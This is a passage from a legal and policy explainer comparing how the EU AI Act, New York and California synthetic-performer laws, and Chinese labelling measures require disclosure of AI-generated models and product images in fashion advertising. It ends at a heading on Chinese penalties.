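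Several German organisations read the guidelines this way. ZAW advises advertisers to label pictures of people who could be real, even if they resemble no actual person. In *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI regulation should be user-friendly*, DIHK, the association of German chambers of commerce, also interprets the duty as covering realistic content with no real counterpart. Wettbewerbszentrale (2026), an association that takes action against unfair competition, recommends interpreting resemblance broadly. In its view, a picture of a woman on a beach is similar enough if it reproduces human physical features, whoever she is.

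One argument against the broad reading is that the word "existing" adds very little to the definition if it excludes only impossible subjects such as dragons, which would not falsely appear authentic anyway. Courts generally prefer an interpretation that gives each word some effect. The broad reading also fits poorly with the Commission's own account of resemblance, which requires an objective comparison between the picture and the subject it simulates. If the woman in a picture is invented, there is nobody to compare her with. Wettbewerbszentrale compares her with people in general, but every realistic figure would then meet the criterion, making it redundant.

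Context also gives the narrow reading some support, because shoppers know that fashion pictures are staged and may treat the model much like a mannequin. They may still expect her to be human, though fewer may do so as synthetic models become more common.

Dataiads, an e-commerce software vendor, follows the narrow reading. It says that generic synthetic models fall only under the provider's duty, and that visible labels are needed only for misleading depictions of identifiable people, which it calls extremely rare in product marketing. That advice is convenient for a company whose customers use such pictures, and it is hard to reconcile with the guidelines, which do not require an identifiable person and also cover products.

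In July 2026, Wettbewerbszentrale described the question of whether synthetic models must be labelled as very disputed and not yet settled by the courts. The arguments from the wording of the Act are good enough that a court could reject the broad reading, which requires a label. But authorities are likely to start from the Commission's guidelines, which favour one. An advertiser who wants to avoid a dispute should label the synthetic model.

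### The four test pictures

Applied to the four test pictures, the guidelines give these results:

| Test picture | Is it a deep fake? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A: invented woman, accurate dress | Probably, but disputed | She could plausibly exist and would appear to be a real model |
| B: digital replica, accurate dress | Yes | The picture resembles a real person who did not pose for it |
| C: real model, flattering generated garment | Yes, if the difference can mislead | The garment looks better than the real one |
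| D: flattering generated product | Yes, if the difference can mislead | The product looks better than the real one |

The replica in picture B needs a label even if the model agreed to it and was paid fairly. Her consent matters under data protection law and the law on personal likenesses, which apply separately, but without a label viewers would not know that she never wore the dress. H&M's practice of tagging its replicas is therefore now a legal requirement for new pictures of this kind in the EU.

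For C, the labelling duty depends on the garment. Suppose Zara's software put a real model in a generated jacket that matched the actual jacket exactly. The picture would still show an event that never happened. Under a strict reading of authenticity it would need a label, but the Commission's tolerance for new arrangements of existing products suggests that it might not. Whether this version of C needs a label is about as uncertain as it is for A.

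Article 50(4) of the AI Act covers images of objects, including consumer goods, as well as images of people. It can therefore apply to the generated jar of face cream in Picture D, unlike the Norwegian and French laws on retouched photographs, which cover only images of people.

### The retailers' objection

In June 2026, a month before the final guidelines, Christel Delberghe, director general of the retail association EuroCommerce, complained about the definition of "deep fake" in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. According to a Reuters report in Claims Journal (2026), she argued that it should not cover AI-generated advertisements that are not intended to mislead, such as a generated living room that shows off a sofa or product pictures that a retailer enhances for presentation.

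The final guidelines match her view on the living room, provided that it does not mislead people about the sofa. They only partly match her view on enhancement, because they allow minor cosmetic adjustments but classify a picture that makes the product misleadingly attractive as a deep fake.

The Commission did not accept her main point about intent. Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* explains that the draft guidelines of 8 May already applied the rules regardless of any intention to deceive. The final version keeps that position. The Commission reasons that Article 50 exists to help people make informed decisions and to protect trust in what they see. An exception for honest intentions would also be easy to abuse, because an authority would have to prove what an advertiser intended when it generated a picture.

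Delberghe's complaint is a stronger objection to the broad reading of "existing" than to the rule on intent. A picture that accurately shows a dress on an invented model involves little risk of fraud, and retailers can fairly object to calling it by the alarming term "deep fake", though the label itself does not have to use that term.

As honest advertisers label more of their pictures, people may also come to assume that anything without a label is genuine, including fakes that fraudsters leave unlabelled. Lewis Silkin gives the example of fraudulent videos in which a fake version of the British financial journalist Martin Lewis promotes investments.

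### Why most advertisements cannot use the lighter regime

Article 50(4) relaxes the duty for deep fakes in works that are evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or similar. The deployer still has to disclose the use of AI, but can do so in a way that does not spoil the work. For example, the disclosure could appear in a film's opening credits, or on the ticket or in a leaflet for an exhibition.

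The European Commission reads the categories for the lighter regime strictly. The work's character must be evident to the people who see it, so an advertising agency's own view that its work is creative is not enough. Content that is exclusively commercial or informative, and recognisable as such, does not qualify. If a deep fake is both informative and creative, its informative character prevails and the ordinary rules apply.

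A product page is a clear example, since its pictures exist to inform buyers about the goods. The Commission lists the teleshopping video and the synthetic influencer among the deep fakes that do not qualify, the influencer because the video focuses solely on the product's functions. A generated picture that falsely implies that a celebrity did something, without any fictional or satirical purpose, does not qualify either.

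The Commission accepts that some advertisements could be evidently creative or fictional. A perfume company might make a short film in which a digital replica of an actress walks through an invented city and the bottle appears only at the end. Viewers would recognise the story as fiction, and the film would tell them little about the perfume. It is harder to argue that a styled picture of a coat that shoppers can order is evidently creative or fictional, even if an art director spent weeks on it.

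Some advertisements need no label because they are too fantastical to be deep fakes. The Commission gives the example of a cheese commercial in which AI-generated mice argue about the best type of cheese.

### What the label looks like

The Code of Practice turns the phrase "clear and distinguishable" into specific instructions. Independent experts wrote it in a process the European Commission's AI Office organised. Signing is voluntary, and about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, according to the Commission. The Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to comply.

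The label's main visual element is the abbreviation "AI" in capital letters of equal height. Signatories to the Code use the English abbreviation unless a national law on language prevents it. The size, colour and typeface can vary as long as people can read and recognise the label. The Code also encourages signatories to state whether AI generated or modified the picture, and to explain what changed, such as a face, in a second layer that viewers can open.

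ZAW tells German advertisers that they can use either "AI" or the German "KI". The Act allows both because it prescribes no particular letters, but a company that has signed the Code should check it before choosing "KI". AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, offers the EU icons in Slovenian on its page *Nabor ikon v slovenskem jeziku za označevanje vsebin, ustvarjenih z UI* and confirms that companies may use other clear labels.

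**Placement.** The label normally goes on the picture itself, for example in the top right corner, where nothing else covers it. A website can instead display it as an overlay that looks like part of the picture. Viewers must be able to recognise the label immediately, without clicking or searching. The small print in the Guess advertisement would probably fail this test because readers could easily miss it.

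The duty applies to each picture and to each person who sees it for the first time. A shop with six generated pictures of a coat should therefore label all six, since a shopper may reach any one of them first through a search engine. ZAW adds that when software automatically crops an advertisement into several formats, the label has to be visible in all of them.

**Video and sound.** A video needs the label at the beginning and, where possible, at regular intervals. At a minimum, the label has to return after an interruption such as a commercial break. Repeating the label helps people who start watching halfway through and makes a short clip more likely to include it. The Code encourages signatories to keep the label on screen throughout where possible and appropriate. An advertisement with sound alone needs a short spoken notice at the start.

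The EU provides three free icons for labelling, which read "AI generated", "AI modified" and just "AI". In user tests in several member states, the icons with an extra word did significantly better for noticeability and clarity than the letters alone. Advertisers can design their own label instead, but CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content* points out that labelling itself is mandatory.

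According to PayTechLaw's *EU AI Act new AI transparency icons explained*, "AI generated" is for content with no human-created elements apart from the prompt, and "AI modified" is for existing human-made content that has been partly changed with AI. Picture C clearly belongs in the second group. Picture A is harder to classify if the shop made it by giving the software a photograph of a real dress and asking for an entirely new image, because the result depends on the photograph but contains no part of it. The basic icon would avoid this problem, and a short explanation such as "model generated with AI" would be more useful to the shopper.

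All three icons disclose a picture's origin. The Code states that its purpose is to inform people about a picture's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness.

A company can comply without signing the Code, but it must then show that its own method is adequate. The European Commission suggests that such companies compare their measures with those in the Code, and warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information. Bird & Bird's *When marketing meets GenAI* advises them to use the Code as a baseline and to document their reasons for any departure from it. Authorities will mainly check whether signatories follow the Code, and can take this into account when setting a fine.

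### Is the brand or its agency responsible?

The deployer is the company with authority over the use of the AI system. The Commission defines this authority as responsibility for deciding to use the system and for how it is used, so a company can be a deployer without operating the software itself.

If a brand commissions an advertisement and leaves the agency to decide whether and how to use AI, the agency is the deployer, not the brand. But a company remains a deployer if contractors or freelancers run the system on its behalf and under its control. A fashion brand that orders 500 pictures with synthetic models, chooses the faces and approves the tool is probably the deployer. A brand whose contracts reserve the right to change models' faces with AI, as some of the drafts that Reuters reviewed did, would also find it hard to argue that it left decisions about AI to the agency.

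The agency may have the legal duty to label a picture that the brand later publishes, crops and sends to other shops. The European Commission expects deployers in long production chains to take proportionate steps to keep the label visible, for example through contracts with their distributors. An agency could require its client to keep the label, and a client could require the agency to disclose every use of AI so that the client does not unknowingly publish a deep fake.

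Broadcasters, publishers and online platforms that only distribute an advertisement are not deployers. Radiozentrale (2026), which promotes radio advertising in Germany, describes a case in which an agency delivers a commercial with a realistic AI voice and no notice, and a listener complains to the radio station. The station has to deal with the complaint, but the legal duty to disclose remains with the deployer.

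The rules also apply outside the EU. An American brand or agency is covered if it foresees that people in the EU will see its deep fake, and posting it on the open internet is enough. Individuals are exempt when they use AI for purely personal purposes, such as generating a picture of themselves in a coat for their friends. But a person who regularly earns money by selling coats online is acting professionally, however small the business.

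### Enforcement and fines

National market surveillance authorities enforce Article 50. They can investigate on their own initiative or after a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a violation. The Commission's AI Office supervises visible labels only in the unusual case where one company supplies both the AI model and the system built on it, and also uses that system to make the deep fake.

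The maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. A retailer with a turnover of 2 billion euros could be fined up to 60 million euros, while the limit for a small shop with a turnover of 500,000 euros would be 15,000 euros. Authorities have to consider how serious the violation was and whether it was deliberate, so the fine for a single missing label should be far below the maximum.

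According to ZAW, Germany's state media authorities supervise the use of AI in advertising under a law the Bundestag passed on 11 June 2026. Competitors and certain associations can also send a formal warning to an advertiser that omits a label and sue to make it stop. These private claims may be a bigger threat than the fines, because a rival retailer has the knowledge and the motive to look for missing labels.

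### The link with the Digital Services Act

The largest online platforms have a related duty under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, to identify and reduce systemic risks such as the spread of disinformation. Article 35(1)(k) of that law lists prominent markings on deceptively realistic images as one measure they can take. The provision applies to images made with any tool, so it could include a conventional photomontage that Article 50 of the AI Act does not cover.

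A platform can offer advertisers a tool for labeling their deep fakes. The European Commission allows advertisers to rely on such a tool for pictures on that platform, as long as the label clearly discloses the use of AI. The advertiser remains responsible for using the tool, and if the same picture appears in the advertiser's own shop, it needs a label there too.

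## What do New York and California require when an advertisement shows an invented person?

Both states require the advertiser to disclose that the person is artificial, even if the advertisement is accurate about the product. New York's law has been in force since 9 June 2026. California's takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also covers AI-generated voices, but it may not apply to still photographs. Both laws use the term "synthetic performer" for a computer-generated figure that appears to be a human performer but is not an identifiable person.

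The New York and California laws are much narrower than the EU AI Act, whose definition of a deep fake includes digital replicas and misleading pictures of products. Of the four test pictures, only A could require a disclosure under either state's law, and it is also the least likely to violate general advertising law.

### New York's law, element by element

Senator Michael Gianaris introduced the New York bill on 9 June 2025, and both houses had passed it by 17 June, according to the bill-tracking site Open States. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 11 December. The law amends § 396-b of the General Business Law, which since 1965 has penalised dealers who advertise goods without making clear that they are dealers.

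As enacted, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) requires a business that deals in a product or service and creates an advertisement for it to "conspicuously disclose" that the advertisement contains a synthetic performer. The duty applies in any medium, but only if the business has actual knowledge that the advertisement contains one.

This wording clearly covers a clothing shop that generates its own pictures. An advertising agency is a harder case. The law firm Skadden describes the law as applying to anyone who produces advertising content, in *Two Newly Enacted New York Laws Will Regulate Certain AI-Generated Images* (2026). Another firm, Croke Fairchild, disagrees and argues in *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) that the main responsibility lies with the brand. That reading fits the text better, because the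 advertisement has to be for something its creator deals in, and an agency doesn't deal in its client's products.

Under the actual knowledge standard, if a boutique buys a picture from an agency and nobody mentions that the model is artificial, the boutique has no duty to disclose it, even if a more attentive owner would have guessed. It is less clear whose knowledge counts inside a large company. The original bill referred to the knowledge of agents and employees, but legislators removed those words. Croke Fairchild points out that good records of how a company makes its pictures could give the company the knowledge that triggers the duty. The firm still recommends keeping them, since deliberate ignorance would look bad in court.

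A synthetic performer is a "digitally created asset" that is made or modified with generative AI or "a software algorithm" and is intended to create the impression of a human performer giving a visual or audiovisual performance. It must not be "recognizable as any identifiable natural performer". A cartoon mascot doesn't qualify because it doesn't give the impression of a human being. A digital human made with conventional visual-effects software may qualify, according to Cooley's *New York Enacts ‘Synthetic Performer’ Disclosure Law for Advertisements*, because the definition isn't limited to AI.

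Retailers should assume that AI-generated fashion models count as synthetic performers. The law's definition of that term includes purely visual performances, and the duty to disclose applies in any medium, which would be odd if only acting on video counted. Croke Fairchild also lists AI-generated models in product photography among the images most likely to need disclosure. However, the law doesn't define "performer" or "performance", so a retailer could argue that a woman who merely stands in a dress isn't performing.

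The law also doesn't define "conspicuously" or prescribe any wording. Croke Fairchild suggests following the Federal Trade Commission's usual standard, which is to put the disclosure close to the figure, make it large enough to notice, and not hide it behind a link. "AI-generated performer" or "This ad includes an AI-created person" would be understandable. The small print in the Guess advertisement would probably fail, partly because it didn't disclose that the woman was invented.

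### What New York's law leaves out

The law excludes advertisements that consist only of sound and those that use AI solely to translate a human performer's words. Dubbing an actor into Spanish is exempt, but Croke Fairchild warns that altering her lip movements to match the Spanish goes beyond translation.

Advertisements for films, television programmes, video games and other expressive works are exempt as long as they use the synthetic performer in the same way as the work does. A trailer can therefore show a game's synthetic hero without a notice. An advertisement for trainers that shows the same hero isn't exempt, because trainers aren't an expressive work.

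Newspapers, broadcasters, streaming services, billboard owners and other media are not liable for publishing somebody else's advertisement. The original bill required them to deal with a violation within five days of written notice to qualify for this exclusion. The enacted text has no such condition, although several published summaries still describe one. Advertisers have no cure period. A platform that generates advertisements for its own services can't use the exclusion, because it is the creator as well as the medium.

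### Extras, hands, penalties and other states

Several practical questions have no answer in the text, and no court has yet supplied one.

If software adds a few passers-by behind a photographed model, Cooley thinks a court could count these digital extras as performers. The law doesn't distinguish between a star and an extra. It is even less certain whether a lone generated hand wearing a watch counts. A video of the hand fastening the strap gives a fairly clear impression of a human performance, much more so than a still picture of a wrist. Croke Fairchild treats disclosure in both cases as a cautious choice, not a settled requirement.

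The civil penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, but the law doesn't define what counts as one violation. If a shop publishes 500 unlabelled pictures of synthetic models, it owes $1,000 if a court treats the whole campaign as one violation and $2,496,000 if the court counts each picture separately. Counting each placement or each day could raise the total further. The law also doesn't specify who enforces it or give shoppers an express right to sue, so Croke Fairchild expects the state's attorney general to bring any cases.

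It is also unclear how far the law applies to sellers outside New York. Loeb & Loeb's *New York Enacts AI Advertising Disclosure Law Focused on 'Synthetic Performers'* says it covers any advertisement New Yorkers can see, wherever the advertiser made it. The law's text supports this less than one might expect, because the older rule on dealers applies to advertisements before the public "in this state", but the new duty doesn't contain that phrase. The law probably applies to a Texas shop that runs advertisements aimed at Brooklyn, but a shop whose website a New Yorker happens to find has a better argument that it isn't covered.

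### California's SB 1050

Senator Angelique Ashby introduced the Californian bill in February 2026. It passed its final votes on 31 August, by 66 to 7 in the Assembly and 40 to 0 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1050* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 16 September as Chapter 246 of the 2026 statutes. It has no urgency clause and specifies no effective date, so it takes effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for new Californian laws.

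GovBuddy's *SB 1050* (2026) reproduces the final wording of California's bill, which makes it unlawful to create an advertisement that "prominently includes" a synthetic performer, and cause a medium to publish it, without a clear and conspicuous disclosure. A synthetic performer is a figure, voice or other representation, made wholly or partly with generative AI, that creates a "realistic impression" of a human performance by no identifiable person. Unlike New York's definition, this one doesn't cover conventional visual effects.

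A synthetic performer appears prominently if any of three conditions is true:

- It is in the foreground and demonstrates or illustrates the product.
- It provides the narration or commercial message, on or off camera.
- It illustrates or reacts to the narration or message.

An invented woman who turns around in a dress meets the first condition. Passers-by on a generated street usually meet none of them, though they may count as "reacting" if they turn to admire the dress. The hand with the watch is in the foreground and demonstrates the product, so the remaining question is whether a hand alone gives the impression of a human performer. Opponents of the bill asked for an exemption for this case, and legislators didn't add one, which gives advertisers a reason to be careful but doesn't prove that the law covers hands.

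The second condition is the biggest difference from New York's law. A radio commercial with an AI-generated voice needs a disclosure, and so does a video in which nobody appears and such a voice describes a jar of face cream. In April, the bill excluded audio-only advertisements, as New York's law does, but the June amendments removed that exclusion.

Advertisers must stay close to one of the law's two model wordings, "this performance features a synthetic performer" or "no human performer is depicted". The second would be false if a real model stood beside the artificial one. The disclosure must also be hard to miss and easy to understand. An earlier draft required it to be close to the performer, but the final text lets the advertiser choose where to put it.

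This makes it hard to use one label everywhere. The letters "AI" alone, the main element of the EU's recommended label, are not enough for California. "This advertisement features an AI-generated synthetic performer" should satisfy both states, though it is awkward to print on a clothing photo. Jablon and Malouf (2026), in *New York Started It. California Looks To Be Next*, warn companies not to assume that complying in one state is enough in the other.

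California exempts expressive works and translation, much as New York does. It also exempts accessibility features such as sign-language overlays, an exemption the opponents had requested.

### Does the Californian law cover still photographs?

Most pictures on a product page are stills, so the law matters much more to clothing retailers if it covers still images. Its definition of an advertisement starts with "any audio, video, or audiovisual message" and then lists statements, audiovisual recordings, digital communications and other representations. If the opening adjectives describe only "message", the law covers a photograph in an online shop as a digital communication, but if they describe everything in the list, it does not.

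The definition of a synthetic performer supports the broader reading, because it includes a "visual" performance as well as an audiovisual one. But the law defines an advertising medium as a business that distributes "an audio or audiovisual advertisement", and *Governor Newsom signs new law to protect workers* describes the law as applying to video and audio advertisements (Governor of California, 2026).

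The bill's history also gives the narrower reading some support. The February version covered "any message", and an April amendment, reprinted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1050 (Ashby)* (2026), inserted "audiovisual" before "message". But the same amendments excluded sound-only advertisements, so legislators may have been thinking of radio rather than photographs.

A court could reasonably decide either way. A retailer that already labels its synthetic models for New York would gain little by removing the label for Californians. The answer is much clearer for video, and services such as Atelier Noir now supply clips of synthetic models along with the pictures.

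### Enforcement in California

A violation of SB 1050 counts as false advertising under existing state law. Public prosecutors can ask a court to stop the advertisement and impose a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. The court must consider how serious and deliberate the conduct was when setting the amount. A violation is also a misdemeanour, punishable by up to six months in jail, a fine of up to $2,500, or both, according to the California Legislature's *SB 1050 (Ashby)*.

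Private plaintiffs can sue only if the violation cost them money, and they can obtain a court order or their money back, but not damages. In *SB 1050 (Ashby)* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection therefore expects public prosecutors to bring almost all the cases. A shopper who received exactly the dress she saw would find it difficult to show that she lost money because the model was artificial.

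The section does not require actual knowledge. But the California Senate Judiciary Committee describes the general false advertising law as covering statements that the advertiser knew or should have known were misleading. A court might therefore excuse a shop whose agency deceived it, but probably would not excuse a shop that never asked its agency about the image.

Media companies do not have to check advertisements in advance. Once a court has found that an advertisement breaks the law, or has ordered its creator to stop, anyone can serve the order on the broadcaster or platform. The company must then remove the advertisement in California as soon as is commercially reasonable and technically feasible, and stop accepting payment for it.

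### Which test pictures need a disclosure?

| Test picture | New York | California from 2027 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: invented woman, accurate dress | Yes, if the advertiser knows | Yes in a video, unclear for a still | She is no identifiable person |
| B: digital replica, accurate dress | No | No | The real model is recognisable |
| C: real model, flattering generated garment | No | No | The laws do not concern the garment |
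| D: flattering generated product | No | No | There is no person |

Picture B is outside both laws because other rules already protect the model. New York's Fashion Workers Act restricts using digital replicas of fashion models without their express consent, according to the 4As' *New York Governor Signs Bill Requiring Disclosure of AI-Generated Performers in Advertising*. California has also extended its law on personal likenesses to replicas, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026). These rules protect the model's control over her image but don't require advertisers to tell shoppers that she never wore the dress.

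The boundary between A and B is less clear than the table makes it look, because neither law specifies who must be able to recognise the person. Most shoppers would not recognise one of the 30 models whose replicas H&M planned, though her friends and her agency would. The sensible reading is that a faithful likeness of a real model is recognisable even if she isn't famous, but a court could disagree.

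Heavy editing can also turn a real person into a synthetic performer. When a white woman's face replaced Shereen Wu's in the fashion-show video, Wu was no longer recognisable. If the new face did not belong to a real person, New York might now require disclosure, even though a real woman had worn the dress on the runway. Ordinary retouching and colour correction don't have this effect.

These laws have little to do with accuracy, as Picture C shows. The retailer could generate a waist seam that the real jacket lacks, and neither law would require it to disclose the change. If the retailer then replaced the photographed model with an invented one, it would need a notice about the model but not about the seam, which falls under general advertising law.

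A different California statute, the AI Transparency Act, does apply to C and D. It requires providers of generative AI systems to put a machine-readable mark, which shoppers may never notice, in the images their systems make or alter, whatever the images show. The act originally covered only systems with more than a million monthly users, but a 2026 amendment removed that threshold, according to Frankfurt Kurnit. From January 2027, large online platforms will have duties to detect such marks or make their contents available to users.

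### Honest advertising and actors' jobs

New York Governor Kathy Hochul said that disclosure protects consumers and respects the creative workforce, according to ABC News' *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'* (2026). California Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed his state's bill at the headquarters of SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, also presented it as protection for consumers and creative workers.

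The actors' union SAG-AFTRA sponsored and helped draft the California bill, and was the main supporter of New York's. According to Loeb & Loeb, New York's definition of a synthetic performer closely follows the one in the union's contract for commercials. This explains the theatrical vocabulary, which suits a speaking spokesperson better than a catalogue model.

The best-known synthetic performer is Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress" created in 2025, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. She has appeared in several advertisements, and her creator compared her future to Scarlett Johansson's. The union objected that the software was trained on real performers' work without permission or pay. Its latest film and television agreement allows studios to use synthetic performers only if they add significant value to a production.

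Neither advertising law goes that far. Ashby said her bill would stop AI from replacing real people, but its text expressly leaves everyone free to create and distribute synthetic content. A retailer can replace every model it employs if it adds the notice. SAG-AFTRA argues more modestly that disclosure gives advertisers and consumers a clear choice. The label can protect jobs only if buyers dislike it or brands fear they will.

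The two purposes also lead to different rules. A law meant only to protect jobs might also cover picture B, because the photographer and stylist can lose a day's work to a replica even when the model is paid. A law meant only to protect buyers would start with pictures C and D.

### Should a label be necessary if nobody is deceived?

Advertisers objected mainly that California's disclosure duty applies even when an advertisement isn't deceptive. The advertising industry said that the law "places severe burdens on ordinary commercial speech", according to MediaPost's *Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026). A coalition led by the technology trade group TechNet (2026) asked legislators to limit the duty to synthetic performers who are likely to deceive a reasonable consumer about a material claim or characteristic of the product. It also wanted 30 days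 to correct mistakes before any enforcement and an end to private lawsuits. The coalition argued that people will learn to ignore labels if harmless advertisements carry them.

The worry that people will ignore labels is fair, and requiring advertisers to disclose "prominently" only partly addresses it. But the coalition's main amendment would have made the law almost redundant, because an advertisement likely to deceive people about a material feature of a product is already unlawful, and a notice about the model would rarely correct the deception. Under the amendment, picture A would have needed no label, and pictures C and D would have been no better regulated than before.

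The California Senate Judiciary Committee supported a broader disclosure duty because some consumers may want to consider whether a company employs human actors before they buy from it, and because a synthetic performer can have a flawless appearance that is impossible in real life. The argument about appearance is persuasive for face cream but weak for a raincoat. It also applies equally to retouched photographs of real people, which neither state requires advertisers to label. The argument about employment is better, but its strength depends on how many shoppers care whether a company hires human actors.

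The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, proposed a different limit in *California’s Senate Bill 1050 takes a narrower approach* (2026). It wanted advertisements to disclose synthetic performers only when they look like genuine testimonials or professional endorsements. California already treats human actors this way. It doesn't require every commercial to disclose that it uses actors, but a notice such as "actor portrayal" is necessary when viewers would otherwise think they were watching a real customer describe her own experience.

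This argument is good for most advertising, because viewers learn nothing about a car from a real person smiling beside it. But the federal rule on testimonials already prohibits invented customers, labeled or not, so California's narrower duty would have added little except in cases such as fake doctors and lawyers.

The comparison with actors is also weaker for clothes, because an actor has worn the jacket she advertises. A careful shopper who reads "No human performer is depicted" can therefore infer that the picture isn't evidence of how the jacket fits anyone. Perhaps few shoppers would draw that conclusion from a notice about performers, and legislators don't appear to have had it in mind.

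### Can a state compel the disclosure?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects advertising, but less strongly than political or artistic speech. Courts also treat laws that compel speech differently from laws that prohibit it, and two Supreme Court decisions set out the main tests.

In *Central Hudson* (1980), the Court held that a government can ban commercial speech that is misleading or concerns unlawful activity. To restrict accurate advertising for a lawful product, the government needs a substantial interest and a carefully designed measure. *Zauderer* (1985) made it easier to require disclosures. A state can generally require an advertiser to include "purely factual and uncontroversial information" that reduces the risk of confusion or deception. The case concerned a lawyer who advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees but didn't mention that they might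 still owe court costs.

California's legislators clearly wrote their bill with *Zauderer* in mind. They declared that consumers have a substantial interest in knowing about synthetic performers, that disclosure is necessary to prevent deception, and that the notice is purely factual. Whether the person shown exists is a question of fact. The burden on advertisers is small because the notice is short and they can adapt its wording and choose its position.

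The difficult part for the state is showing deception. In *Zauderer*, clients could have lost money because of what the advertisement left out. The buyer of the dress in picture A loses nothing obvious, so the state has to argue that a false belief about the model is itself a kind of confusion worth correcting. That argument could fail. In *International Dairy Foods v. Amestoy* (1996), the federal appeals court that covers New York blocked a Vermont law requiring labels on milk from cows treated with a growth hormone, holding that consumer curiosity alone was not a strong enough reason to compel even an accurate statement.

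New York's act is more exposed than California's on this point. It contains no findings about consumers and no definition of "conspicuous". The bill's official justification, as quoted by the law firm MSK, was that undisclosed synthetic performers "contribute to a false news narrative", which is an odd reason to require labels on clothing advertisements. A state lawyer could still argue that people have more than idle curiosity about whether the person recommending a product is real. That argument is strong for a talking spokeswoman but weaker for a silent model or a passer-by, so a court might uphold the duty only for the spokeswoman. California's act expressly allows for such a split, while New York's provides only that the rest of the text survives if a court strikes down one part.

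### The federal order against state AI laws

Hours after Hochul signed New York's law on 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI. It directs the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws in court. It also makes some federal funding, including broadband money, conditional on states not having "onerous" AI laws. The administration was concerned that 50 different sets of rules would slow American companies in their competition with China.

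The executive order doesn't cancel either advertising law. Federal law can override state law (pre-emption), but an executive order is not a statute and can't repeal a state's laws. Overriding a state law would require Congress to legislate or a court to find that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. It is also disputed whether the order was meant to cover a rule requiring a one-line notice about an artificial model, and the order faces legal challenges. It evidently didn't deter California, where no senator voted against SB 1050 nine months later.

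As of 31 August 2026, Croke Fairchild knew of no major lawsuit against New York's law and no guidance from the attorney general on complying with it. Jablon and Malouf expect more states to adopt their own disclosure rules, which may not be similar.

California considered a second such law in 2026. SB 1146 would have required a disclaimer when an advertisement for a health product showed a synthetic performer or a digital replica as a medical professional. It stalled in an Assembly committee on 13 August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1146* (2026). From January, SB 1050 will therefore require the same notice for an invented doctor in a Californian video advertisement as for any other invented person, and no notice for a digital replica of a real doctor.

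## What do China, India, South Korea and other countries require?

China has the broadest rule, requiring sellers who publish AI-made pictures through an online platform to declare them, even if the pictures could not deceive anyone. India's rule applies to software companies and platforms, not advertisers, and covers only realistic depictions of people and events. South Korea requires companies that supply AI services to label the output, but its plan to make advertisers label AI-made advertisements still needs legislation.

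### China's visible and embedded labels

The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) have applied since 1 September 2025. They cover text, images, sound, video and virtual scenes made with AI, and require both visible labels and machine-readable marks. Three groups have duties:

- **Generating services** must put a mark in each file's metadata that identifies the company and gives the file a reference number. Some must also add a visible label.
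- **Platforms** must check the files that users upload and display a notice beside any that appear to be AI-made.
- **Users** must declare AI-made content when they publish it, and label it with the tool that the platform provides.

In China, an AI generation service must add the visible label only where the public is likely to be confused. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* traces this condition to the country's 2022 rules on "deep synthesis". In practice, the requirement covers most software for making fashion pictures. A mandatory national standard, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, lists face generation and text-to-image services as typical examples of services that need the label.

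The standard also requires the label to combine "AI", or the full Chinese term for it, with a word for "generated" or "synthetic", and to appear at the edge or in a corner of the picture. The characters' height must be at least 5% of the length of the picture's shortest side, which is 50 pixels on a picture of 1,000 by 1,500 pixels. A video must show the label from its opening frame for at least two seconds.

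The service may give a shop a picture without the visible label on request, as long as its contract makes the user's own labelling duties clear and it keeps a record for at least six months. The shop must then declare the picture as AI-generated when it publishes it. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter or hide a label.

### How the rules reach a product page

The platform's notice depends on what it finds in the file:

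| What the platform finds | What its notice must tell viewers |
|---|---|
| A mark in the metadata | The picture is AI-generated |
| No mark, but the user declares that AI made it | It may be AI-generated |
| No mark or declaration, but a visible label or other traces of AI | It is suspected to be AI-generated |

Taking a screenshot of an AI-generated picture removes its metadata. If a boutique uploads the screenshot without a declaration, the platform has to detect that the picture is AI-generated. If it fails, shoppers see no notice.

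The measures don't mention shops or advertisements, but Chinese lawyers apply them to both. Fang Caihong, a lawyer in Hangzhou, argues that merchants are users who publish content and must therefore declare pictures of AI-generated models, and that marketplaces must check them. This argument appears in *AI模特“攻占”双十一* (2026), 华龙网's reprint of an investigation by the Shanghai news site The Paper. The measures' wording supports this reading because it covers anyone who publishes through an online content service and makes no exception for commercial pictures.

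The market regulator's guide to making internet advertising recognisable only encourages publishers to add a notice such as "this advertisement uses AI technology", according to 千龙网's *“方桃子”被罚，企业运营AI虚拟人广告的边界在哪？* (2026). The guide doesn't remove the duty to declare, but an advertiser who read only the guide could easily conclude that labelling was optional.

Many shops do not label their AI-generated pictures. *知名品牌网店AI乱象* (易, 2026), a Southern Metropolis Daily investigation, found unlabelled AI-generated models in the online shops of well-known clothing brands, including I.T, MLB and SPAO. One I.T video showed an AI-generated woman presenting a sweatshirt. The only notice was a line of small print at the bottom left, where the platform warned that it suspected the use of AI. The measures intend platforms to add such a warning when a seller declares nothing, but a shopper could easily have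 missed this one.

Some sellers publish false sizing details with AI-generated model images. The Paper found a picture of a three-legged model on the marketplace Pinduoduo, listed with her supposed height, weight, measurements and the size she had tried on. An employee of a company that makes such pictures told its reporters that clients can choose these figures freely. A shopper who relies on the figures may order the wrong size. The same company advertises high-resolution pictures without AI watermarks.

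### Penalties and cases in China

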